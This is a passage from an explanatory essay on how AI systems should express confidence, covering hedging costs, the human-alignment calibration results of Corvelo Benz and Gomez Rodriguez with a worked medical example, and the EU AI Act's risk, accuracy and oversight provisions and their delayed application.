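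If a warning costs $1, an error costs $100 and readers catch 80% of the errors they are warned about, the chatbot should hedge on any answer with less than a 98.75% chance of being correct. But readers who see hedges everywhere may stop paying attention. If they then catch only 10% of those errors, hedging is worthwhile only when that chance is below 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that systems that warn operators of hazards need a low rate of false alarms to prevent alarm fatigue.

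There is a good argument that AI systems should hedge less often and only on the answers most likely to be wrong. This argument does not justify sounding certain about those answers, because a reader who is tired of warnings still loses $100 when a confident answer is wrong.

Developers have to strike this balance in their instructions to models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one version of the company's description of how its models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version listed default behaviours as guidelines for balancing competing goals, including "Express uncertainty" and being as helpful as possible without overstepping. A model under such a policy will probably hedge sometimes, but to know whether it hedges on the answers that are wrong, users need measurements of how often its hedged and unhedged answers are right.

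### When calibrated confidence is not enough

A calibrated score can lead to poor decisions even if the person who reads it understands probability perfectly. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this for decisions with two options in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that the person has her own level of confidence before she sees the AI's, and that she responds consistently to both. For example, if she would treat one patient, she would also treat another for whom her confidence and the AI's are both at least as high.

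An invented example shows how the result arises. A doctor examines 800 patients and has either low or high confidence that each one is ill. An AI gives each patient a 30% or 40% probability of being ill.

| Doctor's confidence | AI's probability | Patients | Ill | Share ill | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 300 | 60 | 20% | Don't treat |
| High | 30% | 100 | 60 | 60% | Treat |
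| Low | 40% | 200 | 80 | 40% | Don't treat |
| High | 40% | 200 | 80 | 40% | Don't treat |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 120 of the 400 patients it gives a 30% chance of being ill are ill, as are 160 of the 400 it gives a 40% chance. The doctor's judgement is useful too, because 47% of the patients she is highly confident about are ill, compared with 28% of the others.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to treat only the 100 patients in the second row. This gives the right decision for 540 of the 800. But a consistent doctor who treats those patients must also treat the 200 in the last row, because her own confidence is the same for both groups and the AI's is higher for the last row. She would then make the right decision for only 500. Her best consistent policy is to treat nobody, which is right for 520.

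The AI's 30% is an average over two very different groups of patients that only the doctor can tell apart. She may have noticed a symptom that is missing from the AI's records and matters only when a patient's scan looks fairly clean. The theorem proves that infinitely many such situations exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also identify a property that prevents the problem, which they call human-alignment. If $h$ is the person's confidence, $b$ the AI's, and $Y = 1$ means that the patient is ill, perfect alignment requires

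$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le \Pr(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'.$$

When either the person's or the AI's confidence rises, the chance of illness must never fall. If this condition holds, a consistent person can always reach the best decisions. If it fails by at most $\alpha$, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, her best consistent policy loses at most $2.5\alpha$ on average. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the maximum loss is 0.5 per patient, but the actual loss is 20 decisions in 800, or 0.025 per patient.

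Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. The doctor in the example would see 20% or 60% instead of 30%, and she would know whom to treat. But she would have to record her own judgement before seeing the score, and the software would have to take that judgement into account.

The evidence so far suggests a modest benefit. When Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data from Vodrahalli and colleagues, people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone on only one of the four tasks. That task, which used city photographs, also had the best alignment, but the tasks differ in many other ways that may explain the result.

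*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a probability from a perfectly calibrated AI and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by controlling which cards people saw.

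Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. But the groups saw different cards, which could explain part of that difference. When two groups saw the same selection of cards and only the AI's probabilities differed, realigning those probabilities improved guesses by about 2 points. The realignment reduced the average misalignment by only about two thirds, so a better method might achieve more.

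### When to show no score

Hu and colleagues accept that a product need not display its confidence estimates. The case for hiding them is strongest when nobody has tested how accurate they are.

Take the traveller who could pay $20 in time to ring her airline or risk a $150 fee. Suppose she would normally ring, but the chatbot shows 95%. If that figure is calibrated, her expected loss from trusting it is $7.50, so she saves $12.50 by not ringing. If such answers are really right only 60% of the time, her expected loss is $60, which is $40 more than the call. Relying on the score pays only if the chance that it is calibrated, rather than that far off, is above

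$$\frac{40}{40 + 12.5} \approx 76\%.$$

A developer can hardly offer that assurance if it has never tested its chatbot on airline rules. Until it runs those tests, the traveller is better off not seeing the chatbot's confidence figure.

This argument depends on what she would do without the score. If she would trust the answer anyway, removing the score doesn't protect her, and she may judge the answer by its length and fluency instead. Telling her that nobody has tested the chatbot on airline rules might be more useful than showing a score or showing nothing.

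Hiding the number is also not enough when the output sounds like a conclusion. For example, a bank investigator told police that Kimberlee Williams had been "recognized".

### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to judge the risks that remain in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers (the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name) must reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. They must also test systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

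Judging each hazard separately is an important protection because, in the example at the start, a provider could not use the 200 minor errors it had removed to excuse an unacceptable rate of severe ones. But Article 9 gives no formula for what is acceptable, and it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving information. An applicant rejected by 20 firms through 20 similar systems may find that no single provider is responsible.

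The Act is more specific about accuracy than about confidence. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, but it does not mention calibration. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* adds that the instructions must cover known circumstances that affect accuracy, performance for particular groups where appropriate, and any information users need to interpret the output. Arguably, users can't interpret a confidence score without a record of how often outputs with that score are correct, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

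*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it and can override the output. Awareness alone may not achieve much. In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, people told to stay sceptical performed worse than those given neutral instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for concentrating on providers, which leaves out some of the causes of automation bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. It also questions how authorities could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias.

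Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. That sounds like the protection Robert Dillon needed, but European or national law can exempt the police on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate. A close resemblance could also mislead two officers who compare the same pair of photographs.

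None of these duties applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery are now due to take effect on 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards will largely determine what "acceptable" and "appropriate" mean in practice. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The bodies writing the standards could still require providers to report calibration as well as accuracy, and to count severe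 errors separately from minor ones.
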